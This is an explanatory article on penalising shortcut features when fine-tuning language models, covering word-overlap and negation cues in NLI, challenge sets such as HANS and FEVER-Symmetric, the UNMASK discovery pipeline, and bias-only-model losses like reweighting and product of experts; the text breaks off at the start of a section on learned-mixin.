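# Penalising spurious features when fine-tuning language models, and whether the gains transfer to other test sets

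## Spurious features, penalties and the three kinds of test set

Fine-tuning takes a language model already trained on a large body of general text and trains it further on a smaller, labelled dataset for one task, such as spotting toxic comments or checking claims against evidence. The model learns the task, but also any habits the dataset's writers and collectors left in it. A *spurious feature*, or *shortcut*, is a property of the input that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the task, so it may not predict the label in other data. One family of methods penalises the model during training for using a known shortcut.

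Most of the evidence on these remedies comes from classifiers and dates from 2019 onwards, but the problem is still current. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) try to remove shortcuts without retraining, by averaging a model's predictions over copies of the input edited to vary the shortcut. They prove that some weighted average of these predictions gives the best predictor that ignores the shortcut. But the right weights depend on the training distribution, and in general nobody can recover them from the trained model and unlabelled test data. This is one reason to address shortcuts during training, when the training data are still available.

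### Why fine-tuning picks up shortcuts

The usual training loss for a classifier is cross-entropy. For each training example, the model gives every label a probability, and the loss is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct label. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.11 when p is 0.9, 0.51 when p is 0.6, and 2.30 when p is 0.1. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average loss.

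Any property of the input that helps a model shift probability towards the correct label lowers the average in that formula, whether or not the property is a reason for the label. The average is lowest for a model whose probabilities match the true label frequencies given everything in the input, including shortcuts. So a model that uses a shortcut is not malfunctioning. *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) makes the same point about video question answering, where the training objective rewards a model for combining a prior learned from its training data with what the video shows.

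*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) formally defines a spurious correlation as one between a label y and an attribute a where P(Y = y | A = a) differs from P(Y = y) in the training data. This condition also covers the word "terrible" in a negative film review, which a sentiment classifier should notice. The other half of the definition, that the feature is not part of the task, requires a judgement about the task. A trained model also does not necessarily learn a correlation that is in the data. *Reliance* is how much the model's prediction changes when someone changes the spurious feature without changing the correct answer.

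### Word overlap in natural language inference

Much of this research uses natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether a premise sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral towards a hypothesis sentence. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced the standard training set, MNLI, which draws on ten genres of written and spoken American English. Crowdworkers read a premise and wrote three new sentences: one definitely correct given the premise, one that might be correct, and one definitely incorrect. This produced 433,000 pairs, about 393,000 of them for training.

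People writing hypotheses this way tend to reuse the premise's words when they want something definitely correct. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted the MNLI training pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. The premise entails the hypothesis in 2,158 of them and does not in 261. The rule "full overlap means entailment" is therefore right for about 89% of these pairs, though in this strict form it covers less than 1% of the training set. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model can handle them by learning a second shortcut about negation while keeping the first.

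The rule has simple counterexamples. The premise "The actor was paid by the judge" contains every word of the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge" but does not entail it. McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a set of 30,000 pairs generated from templates like this one. It covers three versions of the rule, in which the hypothesis reuses the premise's words in any order, copies an unbroken stretch of the premise, or copies a complete grammatical unit of it. Half the pairs for each version are entailments. HANS has only two labels, so "contradiction" and "neutral" answers both count as "non-entailment", and guessing scores 50%.

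McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a 2018 Google model widely used in this literature, on MNLI. It scored 84% on the MNLI test set. On HANS, it was nearly always right when the answer was entailment and far below chance when it was not. It scored 0% when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". A lack of grammatical information probably doesn't explain these failures, because other work had shown that BERT does well on tasks that require telling a verb's subject from its object. The test items are also fair, since linguists scored 97% on them and crowdworkers scored 76%, with the crowdworkers making errors at almost the same rate on entailments and non-entailments.

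### The general objective

Ordinary fine-tuning minimises the task loss alone. The penalised version minimises

L = L_task + λ · P

where P is a number that grows with the model's use of the shortcut and λ, the *penalty strength*, sets how much that number counts. At λ = 0 the formula gives back the *unpenalised baseline*, the same model fine-tuned on the same data with the ordinary loss. Methods differ mainly in what they choose for P, since nobody can write down "use of the shortcut" directly and every P is a stand-in for it.

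Some methods reshape the loss instead of adding a term to it. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) weight the loss on each training example so that give-away phrases no longer predict a label in the weighted data. In *Mind the Trade-off*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) instead change the targets, training the model towards a less confident distribution over the labels on examples where the shortcut alone would give the right answer. The word "penalty" covers both kinds of method, because in both a model that relies on the shortcut ends training with a higher loss than it otherwise would.

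### A worked example

Suppose a task has two equally common labels. The task evidence, meaning everything in the input that properly bears on the answer, points to the right label 80% of the time. A shortcut agrees with the label 90% of the time in training and is independent of the task evidence given the label.

The choice between the shortcut and the task evidence matters only when they conflict. The shortcut is right and the task evidence is wrong in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of all examples, while the reverse is true in 0.8 × 0.1 = 8%. The best available policy on the training distribution is therefore to follow the shortcut every time, so the task evidence affects the model's confidence but never changes its answer.

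| Test data | Model that follows the shortcut | Model that ignores the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut agrees with the label 90% of the time, as in training | 90% | 80% |
| Shortcut uninformative (agrees 50% of the time) | 50% | 80% |
| Shortcut reversed (agrees 10% of the time) | 10% | 80% |

The loss also favours using the shortcut. The lowest average cross-entropy on the training distribution is 0.50 with the task evidence alone, 0.33 with the shortcut alone and 0.25 with both. Suppose we add a penalty λP, where P is 1 for the model that uses both and 0 for the model that ignores the shortcut. Between these two models, training favours the one that ignores the shortcut only when λ exceeds about 0.25, the difference between their cross-entropies.

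A penalty that works perfectly here lowers the score on the original benchmark by ten points, because the model had been getting those answers right by using a feature that isn't part of the task. A successful penalty can therefore reduce in-distribution accuracy, and a penalised model that still scored 90% on this benchmark would have to be using the shortcut.

Utama and colleagues set a stricter standard. They argue that a model that improves for the right reasons should stay accurate on unambiguous examples that the baseline already got right, even those that contain the shortcut. In the worked example, no method could keep everything the baseline got right. A model that ignores the shortcut loses the 18% of examples that only the shortcut predicts correctly and gains the 8% that only the task evidence predicts correctly. Their standard makes sense where the input determines the answer,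 so the disagreement is about how often it does.

At the other extreme, the task evidence is perfect, and a model loses nothing by dropping the shortcut. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows that the model still learns the shortcut. The inputs contain one feature that gives the label exactly, a shortcut that agrees with the label 90% of the time in training and 10% at test, and 298 dimensions of random noise. The shortcut is ten times larger in scale than the exact feature. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples got every training example right but fewer than 40% of the test examples.

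This happens because cross-entropy keeps falling after a model classifies every training example correctly, as the scores grow more decisive. Gradient descent then moves towards the solution that separates all the examples by a fixed margin with the smallest weights. A large-scale feature needs only a small weight, so the model can use the shortcut for nine examples in ten and fit the remaining tenth by memorising their noise. Puli and colleagues prove that, when the shortcut is strong enough and large enough in scale, this combination needs smaller weights than any solution that relies more on the exact feature. The memorised noise doesn't help on new data, so the model fails there wherever the shortcut does. Their remedy is another reshaped loss, which starts to rise again when the margin on an example gets too large.

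Real datasets lie between the two cases. In MNLI, the evidence for the label is clearly imperfect. Five people labelled each test pair, and all five agreed on only 58% of the pairs. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) manually examined 40 MNLI items that Llama 3.1 405B, then Meta's largest model, had got "wrong", and found some ambiguity in every one. When the text leaves the label open, a cue about how crowdworkers write helps predict it, so a model that stops using the cue will probably score slightly lower on the benchmark.

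### Raising the prevalence of a shortcut

In *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, Singh (2026) varied how often a shortcut appeared in the training data to test how common it has to be before it does damage. Singh used two small models, Meta's Llama 3.2 1B and Google's Gemma 3 1B, and the SST-2 task of labelling sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. In a chosen share of the 2,000 training examples, Singh put negative sentences in capitals and positive ones in lower case, and left the rest unchanged.

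When the training data had no capitalisation cue, Llama scored 93.2% on shortcut-free text and Gemma 91.8%. With the cue on 99% of training examples, Llama fell to 49.0% and Gemma to 60.2%. Llama's score is close to chance, which is also roughly what the worked example gives for a model that follows an uninformative shortcut. The cue also did harm at lower prevalence. At 90%, accuracy was higher on text with the cue than on text without it, by 14.4 points for Llama and 17.4 for Gemma. At 95%, the gaps were 17.8 and 19.0 points.

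A second cue put "Speaker 1:" in front of positive sentences and "Speaker 2:" in front of negative ones. In principle, a model could use the prefix where there is one and read the sentence where there isn't, without losing accuracy on shortcut-free text. At 99% prevalence, Llama was still about 30 points worse without the prefix, and Gemma about 15. This is probably because 99% of 2,000 leaves only 20 examples from which the model has to learn the task itself. Singh also ran the 99% setting with 10,000 training examples, mainly to test a penalty on the models' internal representations. There the unpenalised Llama had a prefix gap of 14 points, and its shortcut-free accuracy under the capitalisation cue rose from 49.0% to 69.6%. Gemma's accuracy under the capitalisation cue rose only from 60.2% to 61.2%, so more data does not reliably fix the problem.

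Word overlap in MNLI did less harm than the artificial cues. Singh marked each pair as high or low overlap and filled 99% of the training set with pairs in which high overlap went with entailment and low overlap with non-entailment. Llama then scored 95.8% on test pairs that fit the pattern and 81.1% on a balanced set, while Gemma scored 93.7% and 82.3%. Both models have one billion parameters, and the main figures come from a single random seed, so the overall trends are more reliable than the exact scores.

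### The three kinds of test set

The *original benchmark* is held-out data drawn in the same way as the training data, and accuracy on it is *in-distribution accuracy*. It measures how well the model fits the training distribution, and a shortcut helps there as much as it did in training. MNLI comes with two such sets, a "matched" one from the five genres in the training data and a "mismatched" one from five other genres. The mismatched set is a harder test in that its premises come from new genres. But the same pool of crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses for both sets under the same instructions, and McCoy and colleagues suspect that the overlap shortcut comes from that process and not from any one genre.

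A *challenge set* is a test set built so that following one known shortcut gives wrong answers. In HANS, every pair has full word overlap, so overlap carries no information about the label. A model that always predicts entailment from overlap scores 100% on the entailments and 0% on the rest, which averages to 50%. The two scores are worth reading separately, because a model that has only learned to predict entailment less often when overlap is high can improve on the non-entailments while getting worse on the entailments.

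FEVER-Symmetric serves a similar purpose for fact verification. In the FEVER dataset, a model reads a claim and a piece of evidence and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient. Schuster and colleagues trained BERT on the claims alone. A deliberately weak model like this, which sees only the shortcut, is called a *bias-only model*. Theirs reached 61.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for always guessing the most common label. Phrases such as "did not" helped it predict that a claim was refuted, because annotators had often made false claims by negating true ones. For each of 239 original pairs, the researchers then wrote a second claim and a second piece of evidence stating a contrary fact, and matched each claim with each piece of evidence. In the resulting 956 pairs, every claim appears once with evidence that supports it and once with evidence that refutes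 it, so the claim alone does not help a model predict the label. BERT trained on FEVER scored 86.2% on the original supported and refuted pairs and 58.3% on the new ones.

*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) introduces a paraphrase detection dataset of 108,463 sentence pairs that share nearly all their words but may differ in meaning, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". The usual training set, Quora Question Pairs, has few pairs that share their words but differ in meaning, and about 80% of its pairs with identical words are paraphrases. BERT trained on Quora scored over 90% on Quora but 33% on the part of PAWS made from Quora questions. About 31% of the pairs in that part are paraphrases, so BERT did hardly better than always answering "paraphrase".

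A gain on a challenge set is good evidence that the model relies less on the shortcut the set tests, but not much evidence about other shortcuts or about whether the model has replaced this one with anything better.

The original benchmark can sometimes supply its own challenge set. In CivilComments, as packaged in *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for testing models under changed conditions, the task is to classify online comments as toxic or non-toxic. The shortcut is the mention of a demographic identity, and the data include labels for eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. Splitting the comments that mention each identity by toxicity gives 16 overlapping groups, and *worst-group accuracy* is the lowest accuracy on any of them. In the runs by Ravuru and Srivastava, BERT with ordinary fine-tuning correctly classified 92.6% of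 all comments in the test set and 59.0% of those in its worst group.

An *other distribution* is a test set for the same or a related task that comes from a different source and wasn't built around the penalised feature. It comes closest to measuring whether the model got better at the task, which is usually what people want to know, but its results are the hardest to interpret. In the worked example, a model that ignores the shortcut scores 80% on any test set, while a model that follows it scores the percentage of examples on which the shortcut gives the right answer. If that is 85% on the new data, the penalised model scores five points lower even though the penalty worked as intended.

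This is a concern for SNLI, an earlier NLI dataset often used to test models trained on MNLI. Its premises are image captions, so the text is different, but MNLI's collection method closely follows SNLI's, and the two datasets probably share some shortcuts. Adversarial NLI (ANLI) differs more from MNLI. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, gave people a passage and a target label and had them write hypotheses until a model answered wrongly. Other people then checked the label, and only confirmed failures went into the development and test sets. The process ran for three rounds, with stronger models each time.

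The BERT model that served as the opponent in ANLI's first round scores 0% on that round by design and about 29% on the other two, where random guessing would score 33%. A gain of a point or two from such low scores is hard to interpret. Larger models have more room to show a difference. In 2024, the best of the six that Madaan and colleagues tested scored far higher than BERT on the third round, though none passed 70%.

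An unchanged score on another distribution can also be misleading. In *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning*, a fine-tuned model matched its base model's accuracy on Perception Test, a video benchmark in a format it had not trained on, but its accuracy when given only the text of the questions had risen by 17 points.

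## Choosing the feature to penalise

A feature is a suitable target for a penalty if it predicts the label in the training data, is irrelevant to the task, and is used by the particular model being fine-tuned. These conditions are easy to confuse. If the model ignores the feature, there is nothing to penalise, even if the first two conditions hold. Counting how often the feature occurs with each label settles the first condition, and an experiment on the trained model can settle the third, but the second is a matter of judgement.

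### Finding candidates

UNMASK, the pipeline that Ravuru and Srivastava published in August 2026, automates answering the first and third questions. For MNLI, it starts from 5,000 training pairs. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, reads them in batches of 40 without their labels and proposes up to five surface patterns at a time. It writes each pattern as a line of Python that returns true or false for any premise and hypothesis. For example, one line checks whether the hypothesis contains "no", "not", "never" or another word from a fixed list. Each line can later run on the whole training set, check whether an edit has removed the pattern, and sort examples into groups for a debiasing method.

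GPT-4o produced 625 candidate patterns, and merging those with near-identical descriptions left 395. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, compared each line of code with its description and its output on the source examples, and GPT-4o rewrote the faulty ones. This left 301 patterns. Merging patterns that resembled each other and fired on many of the same examples reduced the total to 172.

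The statistical filter then counts how often each pattern and each label occur together and apart. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of an association at least as strong as the observed one if the pattern and label were unrelated. With 172 patterns and three labels, there are 516 tests, and about 26 would be significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. The pipeline therefore applies a correction that limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results to 5%.

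A pattern must also have an odds ratio of at least 1.5, meaning that the odds of the label are at least 1.5 times as high with the pattern as without it. The ratio for negation words in the hypothesis is 2.86. About 53% of pairs with such a word are contradictions, compared with about 28% of pairs without one.

Each association must then hold on the 30% of examples that the first test did not use. Finally, the pipeline drops patterns that appear in nearly every example with their label or predict the label poorly, groups those that often occur together, and keeps the ten best representatives. For MNLI, these included three versions of word overlap, several kinds of negation and one pattern based on length. Ravuru and Srivastava repeated the discovery stages with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b instead of GPT-4o and found the same three families for about $3.

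### Testing whether the model uses them

UNMASK first checks examples that contain the pattern but whose correct label is not the one associated with it. A model that relies on the pattern should wrongly predict the associated label unusually often on these examples. All ten patterns passed this screen for both BERT and RoBERTa, a 2019 Facebook model with a similar design and more pretraining. But these examples may differ from the rest in other ways, so the pipeline then changes the text.

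GPT-4o rewrites an example to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label the same. The Python test checks that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B must choose the same label without being shown it. Failed edits go back to GPT-4o with feedback. The pipeline then measures how much the model's probability for the associated label changes from the original text to the edited one. It counts the model as using the pattern if the probability falls by more than three percentage points on average and a paired t-test gives p < 0.01.

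| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Average shift for BERT (points) | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise and hypothesis share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Used | Used |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Used | Used |
| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Used | Used |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | Used | Not used |
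| "Always" or "every" in premise, "never" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six, and these results were the same in all three training runs. The three patterns that only BERT used all predict the contradiction label. Two models fine-tuned on the same data can therefore need different penalties, and a shortcut found in someone else's model may not be one that your own model uses.

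Ravuru and Srivastava take the last row of the table as evidence that a high odds ratio does not guarantee that the model uses the feature. The general point is right, but this row is weak support for it. The shift is almost as large as the one for negation words, but it was measured on only 27 edited pairs, compared with 421 for negation words. They calculate that a test that small had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the observed size. A shift with the same size and spread would need about 120 pairs to have an 80% chance of passing the pipeline's threshold.

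The edits are mostly sound. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits, half from MNLI and half from CivilComments, and found that 94 kept the correct label and 98 removed the pattern. However, five of the 50 MNLI edits failed on a strict reading, for example because they softened "never" to "rarely". If a tenth of the edits really changed the correct label and the model's predictions reflected this, that alone could lower the average probability by several points. Bad edits are still unlikely to explain the whole effect, because the reviewer considered all five failures borderline and some of the same edits that shifted BERT's probabilities barely shifted RoBERTa's.

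Sentiment gave a very different result. On two film-review datasets, SST-2 and IMDB, the filter picked out words such as "stupid" and "excellent", with average odds ratios of about five. Thirteen of these patterns occurred often enough to test, and BERT used none of them by this measure. The average shifts were 0.26 points on SST-2 and 0.67 on IMDB. BERT may still respond to the word "stupid", since the edits kept each review's sentiment and the rest of the text, or the replacement wording, still supported the same answer. The experiment covers one model and one training run, but it suggests that the editing test can rule out features that correlation alone would mark as spurious.

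### What the pipeline can miss

UNMASK only finds features that someone can write as an executable test. A topic, a writing style or a subtle difference between annotators may predict the label even if no short line of code can detect it. Relying on executable tests also affects what the edits measure. In one published example, the hypothesis claims that neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples may take the pagoda form because no one knows the style. After the edit, the temples "cannot" use that form because the style is "unknown". The edit passes because neither word is on the test's list, but the hypothesis still contains a negation. A model that relied on negation in general could therefore appear to rely on it less than it does.

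The same edit removes four of the ten patterns at once. By default, an edit removes all the patterns that occur together, so the shift is an upper bound on what any one of them contributes. For CivilComments, the researchers also removed patterns one at a time while keeping the others, and one of BERT's ten, interjections, no longer passed. An edit also can't hold everything else fixed. To leave a premise and hypothesis with at most two words in common, GPT-4o has to rephrase a lot, and a model might be less sure of a heavily rephrased entailment even if it had never learned the overlap shortcut.

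The most serious gap is that a proposed pattern can be relevant to the task. Six of the ten CivilComments patterns contain identity terms, which are proper targets for a penalty. Another contains insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", and removing those lowered BERT's probability of toxicity by 67 points, the largest shift of all. BERT does seem to rely on these words too much, since the edited comments were still toxic. But insults are a large part of what makes a comment toxic, and a penalty that taught the model to ignore them would do damage. UNMASK asks GPT-4o to propose only patterns that are not essential to the task, so this one should not have been proposed.

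### Whether every simple correlation is spurious

One way to avoid judging each feature separately is to declare all of them spurious. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take this position in *Competency Problems* for tasks that require understanding language. Negation, sarcasm or metaphor can reverse the effect of any word, so in their view no single word should carry information about the label. They define a "competency problem" as one in which every label is equally likely given any single feature. By this standard, even "amazing" is a spurious feature in film reviews, because it appears mostly in positive ones. They accept that using the word helps a system that only has to sort reviews, but object that the system's success then reveals little about whether it understands how people express sentiment.

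They also explain why such correlations are so common. Suppose that a word is equally likely to appear with either of two labels, but the people building the dataset discard a fraction r of the examples that pair it with label 0. Among the remaining examples that contain the word, the share with label 1 is 1/(2 − r). For r = 0.2 that is 56%, however much data they collect. More data only makes the imbalance easier to detect, as the test statistic shows:

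z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here p̂ is the observed share of the label among the n occurrences of the word, and p₀ is the share expected without bias. SNLI has three labels, so p₀ is 1/3. A word that appears with one label 40% of the time has a z of 1.4 after 100 occurrences and 14 after 10,000. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words with a strict correction, which puts the threshold at about 5. This word would cross it after roughly 1,200 occurrences.

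Models pick up these weak correlations too. Gardner and colleagues fed single words to a model fine-tuned on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z with the 50 lowest. The model gave the label a higher average probability for the high-z words, by 8 to 15 points depending on the label. Single-word inputs are unnatural, so the result may not carry over to whole sentences.

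Two replies appeared in 2022. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, separates two properties that are often conflated when a feature is called "spurious": whether it correlates with the label, and whether changing it leaves the label the same. If reviewers happen to like pizza, the word "pizza" predicts a positive review, but replacing it with "sushi" doesn't change the sentiment. A word can also affect the sentiment without predicting it. Suppose that half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones use a negated verb, as in "wasn't disappointing" and "wasn't great". Then neither the verb nor the adjective predicts the label by itself, although changing either one reverses the sentiment. The harmful features are those that correlate with the label but don't affect it. Finding them takes knowledge of the task, such as knowing that actors' names shouldn't affect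 the sentiment of a review.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, extend the argument about single words to combinations of words. Their example has four training texts, of which "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word appears equally often with both labels, so this is a competency problem. A model can still memorise the pairs, learn that "very good" is positive, and get "not very good" wrong. Pairs of words would then need balancing too, followed by longer combinations. Balancing every combination up to the length of the longest text would leave a model nothing to learn from the data. They also argue that some correlations are worth keeping as defaults. For example, people are usually happy to receive a gift, and a reader who knows this will understand most stories better but misread a few.

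Gardner and colleagues' position is useful for designing a test of language understanding, but it gives little help in choosing which feature to penalise, because almost every common word in a large dataset would qualify.

### Features that matter without settling the answer

Eisenstein's distinction still leaves a difficult case. In NLI the word "not" predicts contradiction partly because crowdworkers often negated the premise when they needed a false statement. But removing it from a hypothesis usually changes the right answer. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, sort features by two probabilities taken from the theory of causation:

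- The *probability of necessity* starts from examples that have the feature and the label. It is the chance that the label would change if something else that fits the context replaced the feature.
- The *probability of sufficiency* starts from examples that have neither. It is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label.

A director's name in a film review has a low probability of both necessity and sufficiency, so it is irrelevant. The word "not" has a high probability of necessity for contradiction but a low probability of sufficiency, and the same is true of word overlap for entailment. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor", but changing a word in the second sentence to "teacher" or "liked" makes the pair neutral. Joshi and colleagues argue that most of the shortcuts studied in language tasks are necessary in this sense. They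 disagree with Gardner and colleagues, and hold that a good model should depend on such a feature and goes wrong only when it fails to use the rest of the sentence.

The right test depends on whether the model needs the feature. It doesn't need a director's name, so one can swap the name and check that the prediction stays the same. The same test would penalise a model for taking "not" into account. For a necessary feature, the test has to keep the feature fixed and vary the correct answer, as HANS does with full word overlap. But changing the answer means changing other words, and the model may fail because of those words instead.

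Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on MNLI. It correctly classified 56.2% of the non-entailments in HANS and 93.6% of the high-overlap non-entailments in MNLI's development set. For BERT, the figures were 12.9% and 82.5%. HANS uses constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as passives and "probably", so part of the drop may come from unfamiliar grammar rather than the overlap shortcut.

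The distinction also affects what a penalty should do. When Joshi and colleagues removed information about word overlap from a model's internal representations, its accuracy fell sharply on non-entailments with high overlap, which are the examples debiasing is supposed to help. Removing information about a planted "!!" had little effect. They argue that the model needs overlap in combination with other features, and that erasing overlap destroys the combination.

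*Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers* (2023) proposes a penalty for features that have some real effect on the label. It measures a feature's learned effect as the average difference between the model's output with the feature and without it, and penalises the gap between that and an estimate of the feature's true effect on the label. Setting the estimate to zero trains the model to ignore the feature, as the usual penalties do. The method depends on the accuracy of the estimate, which has to separate the real effect of "not" from the crowdworkers' habit of using it.

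Estimating the two probabilities properly requires people to relabel edited examples, which is expensive. Joshi and colleagues think that knowledge of the task is often enough to tell a high probability of necessity from a low one. However, they concede that their categories do not show which training method suits a necessary feature.

### Which of two features a model learns

When several candidate features remain, it helps to know which one the model is likely to learn during fine-tuning. In recent experiments, researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, on data in which two features always occurred together. In one case, all the passages in one class were in Spanish and contained code, while those in the other were English prose. The researchers then separated the two features by testing the model on Spanish prose and English code, and found that it had learned to classify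 by language.

They repeated this for 663 pairs drawn from 37 features and fitted a single number to each feature, its *strength*. The model's preference for feature A over feature B, measured in log-odds on the conflicting examples, is roughly the strength of A minus the strength of B. A gap of 5 corresponds to odds of about 150 to 1. Chess ratings are similar in that the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result of a game. When the researchers left one pair out and used the others to predict which feature the model preferred, they were correct 92.4% of the time.

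Language and leetspeak (spelling with digits in place of letters) were among the strongest features. Lying, harmful advice and sycophancy were among the weakest, so a classifier meant to detect lies is especially likely to learn a different feature if one also fits its training data. When the fine-tuned model clearly favoured another feature over lying, making every sentence in the false passages an outrageous lie did not reverse that preference. Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually moved the model towards it.

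The strengths also help predict when a penalty is unnecessary. The researchers added a group of examples in which the features conflicted and the label followed the weaker one. Adding them was enough for the model to get the other conflicting group right in 69% of cases, but consistently failed when the gap in strength exceeded about 12.7. When two features were nearly equal, about 40% of training runs produced a model that gave almost every input the same label, and retraining on the same data sometimes changed which feature the model followed. A single training run is therefore unreliable for comparing features of similar strength.

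AI agents did most of the work on these experiments and nobody reviewed the code in detail, so the broad pattern is more trustworthy than the exact figures. The two features also always agreed in the training data, while most real shortcuts have exceptions that a model can learn from.

### A decision procedure

1. Write the suspected feature as a test that a program can run, and count how often it goes with each label. Check the association on examples that played no part in finding it. If it disappears, drop the feature.
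2. Take a few dozen examples that contain the feature, change it, and ask people whether the correct answer changes. If it rarely does, the model should ignore the feature. If it often does, penalise only the excess reliance. If adding the feature nearly always produces the label, it is evidence for the task and needs no penalty.
3. Fine-tune the unpenalised baseline with several random seeds and measure its reliance, using edits that keep the correct answer. Remove one feature at a time and aim for at least 100 edited pairs, because a null result from 27 pairs settles very little.
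4. If the model relies on the feature, see whether you can collect examples that break the correlation. Where these are scarce or don't help, use a penalty, starting with the feature that has the largest measured effect.

If every feature you can name has been ruled out but the model still fails on unusual examples, some methods use a weak model's predictions in place of a named shortcut, and others look for a suspect direction in the fine-tuned weights.

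## Penalties built from a model of the shortcut

After choosing a feature, researchers still have to identify which training examples the shortcut solves. Much of the research does this with a bias-only model, which uses only the shortcut. When the bias-only model is confident and right about an example, the main model could also get it right without doing the task, so the loss rewards the main model less for a correct answer. After training, the main model makes its predictions without the bias-only model.

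### Training the bias-only model

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, built a model of the word-overlap shortcut in MNLI. It is a linear classifier that takes five numbers as input for each pair: whether the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise, whether all its words occur in the premise, what percentage of them do, and the average and maximum word-vector distance between words in one sentence and their closest matches in the other. The classifier has no access to the words themselves, so it cannot determine who did what to whom. They also made it split the probability of non-entailment evenly between "neutral" and "contradiction", and gave entailments and non-entailments equal total weight so that learning which is more common would not improve its performance.

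Another common design hides part of the input from the bias-only model. The FEVER classifier, for example, reads only the claim. *DBR* (2025) uses a one-layer network that relies on a limited set of words. Ravuru and Srivastava fed a shallow model the true/false patterns from UNMASK, and the resulting penalty raised BERT's HANS score by about 11 points.

In the formulas below, b and p are the label probabilities from the bias-only model and the main model, and b_y is the probability that the bias-only model gives to the correct label, y. The bias-only model usually trains on the same examples as the main model, so it has to be too simple to memorise them. Otherwise b_y would be close to 1 on every example, and the loss would discount the whole dataset.

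### Example reweighting

The simplest method multiplies each example's loss by one minus b_y:

L = −(1 − b_y) · log p_y

An example with b_y = 0.9 keeps a tenth of its usual weight, and one with b_y = 0.05 keeps 95% of it. This shifts training towards examples where the shortcut fails, so the method only works if the training data contains some.

Clark and colleagues tested this limit by adding a token to each MNLI hypothesis that named one of the three labels and was correct only 3% of the time. A model could use the token to almost rule out one label, but not to choose between the other two. The bias-only model therefore gave the correct label a probability of about 50% on nearly every example, so the examples received almost equal weights. When the tokens were random at test time, a recurrent network scored 68.1% with ordinary training and 70.4% with reweighting, compared with 78.9% for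 a network trained on random tokens. Product of experts, which uses the bias-only model's probabilities for all three labels instead of only the correct one, reached 77.3%.

### Product of experts

This method combines the two models' predictions during training and applies cross-entropy to the result:

p̂ = softmax(log p + log b)

L = −log p̂_y

Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Here, this is equivalent to multiplying the two models' probabilities for each label and rescaling the products so they sum to one. In Clark and colleagues' version, training changes only the main model's weights.

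Suppose the bias-only model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 and the other two 0.05 each, while the main model gives the same labels 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Multiplying the two models' probabilities gives 0.54, 0.015 and 0.005, which sum to 0.56, so the combined probability of the correct label is 0.54/0.56, or 0.964. Under cross-entropy, the gradient on the correct label's logit (its score before softmax) has size one minus the label's probability, so it shrinks from 0.40 under the ordinary loss to 0.036 under the combined one.

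If the bias-only model instead gives 0.9 to the main model's second choice and 0.05 to the correct label, the combined probability falls to 0.098 and the gradient grows to 0.90. The main model has to outweigh the bias-only model's mistake, so training keeps raising its score for the correct label even when that label is already its first choice. If the bias-only model gives every label the same probability, the loss is ordinary cross-entropy.

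The method has a justification in probability theory. If the shortcut and the rest of the input are independent given the label, Bayes' rule makes the probability of a label given the whole input proportional to

p(label | rest of input) · p(label | shortcut) / p(label)

When the labels are equally common, the division makes no difference. The bias-only model supplies the middle term, so in the earlier worked example the product fits the training data best when the main model ignores the shortcut and predicts from the rest of the input alone. If the main model also used the shortcut, the product would count it twice and be overconfident.

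### Learned-mixin

The independence assumption often fails. Clark and colleagues showed what can happen when it does by adding two tokens to each MNLI hypothesis. The token at the front matched the label 90% of the time in four-fifths of the examples and was random in the rest. The token at the end indicated which kind of example it was, but the bias-only model saw only the front token.

The main model learned to cancel the bias-only model's prediction wherever the end token marked it as unreliable. That prediction was absent at test time, so the correction became a bias against the label matching the front token. On those examples, the main model gave that label an average probability of 22.5%, compared with 33% for an unbiased model.

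Learned-mixin lets the main model decide how far to trust the bias-only model on each input:

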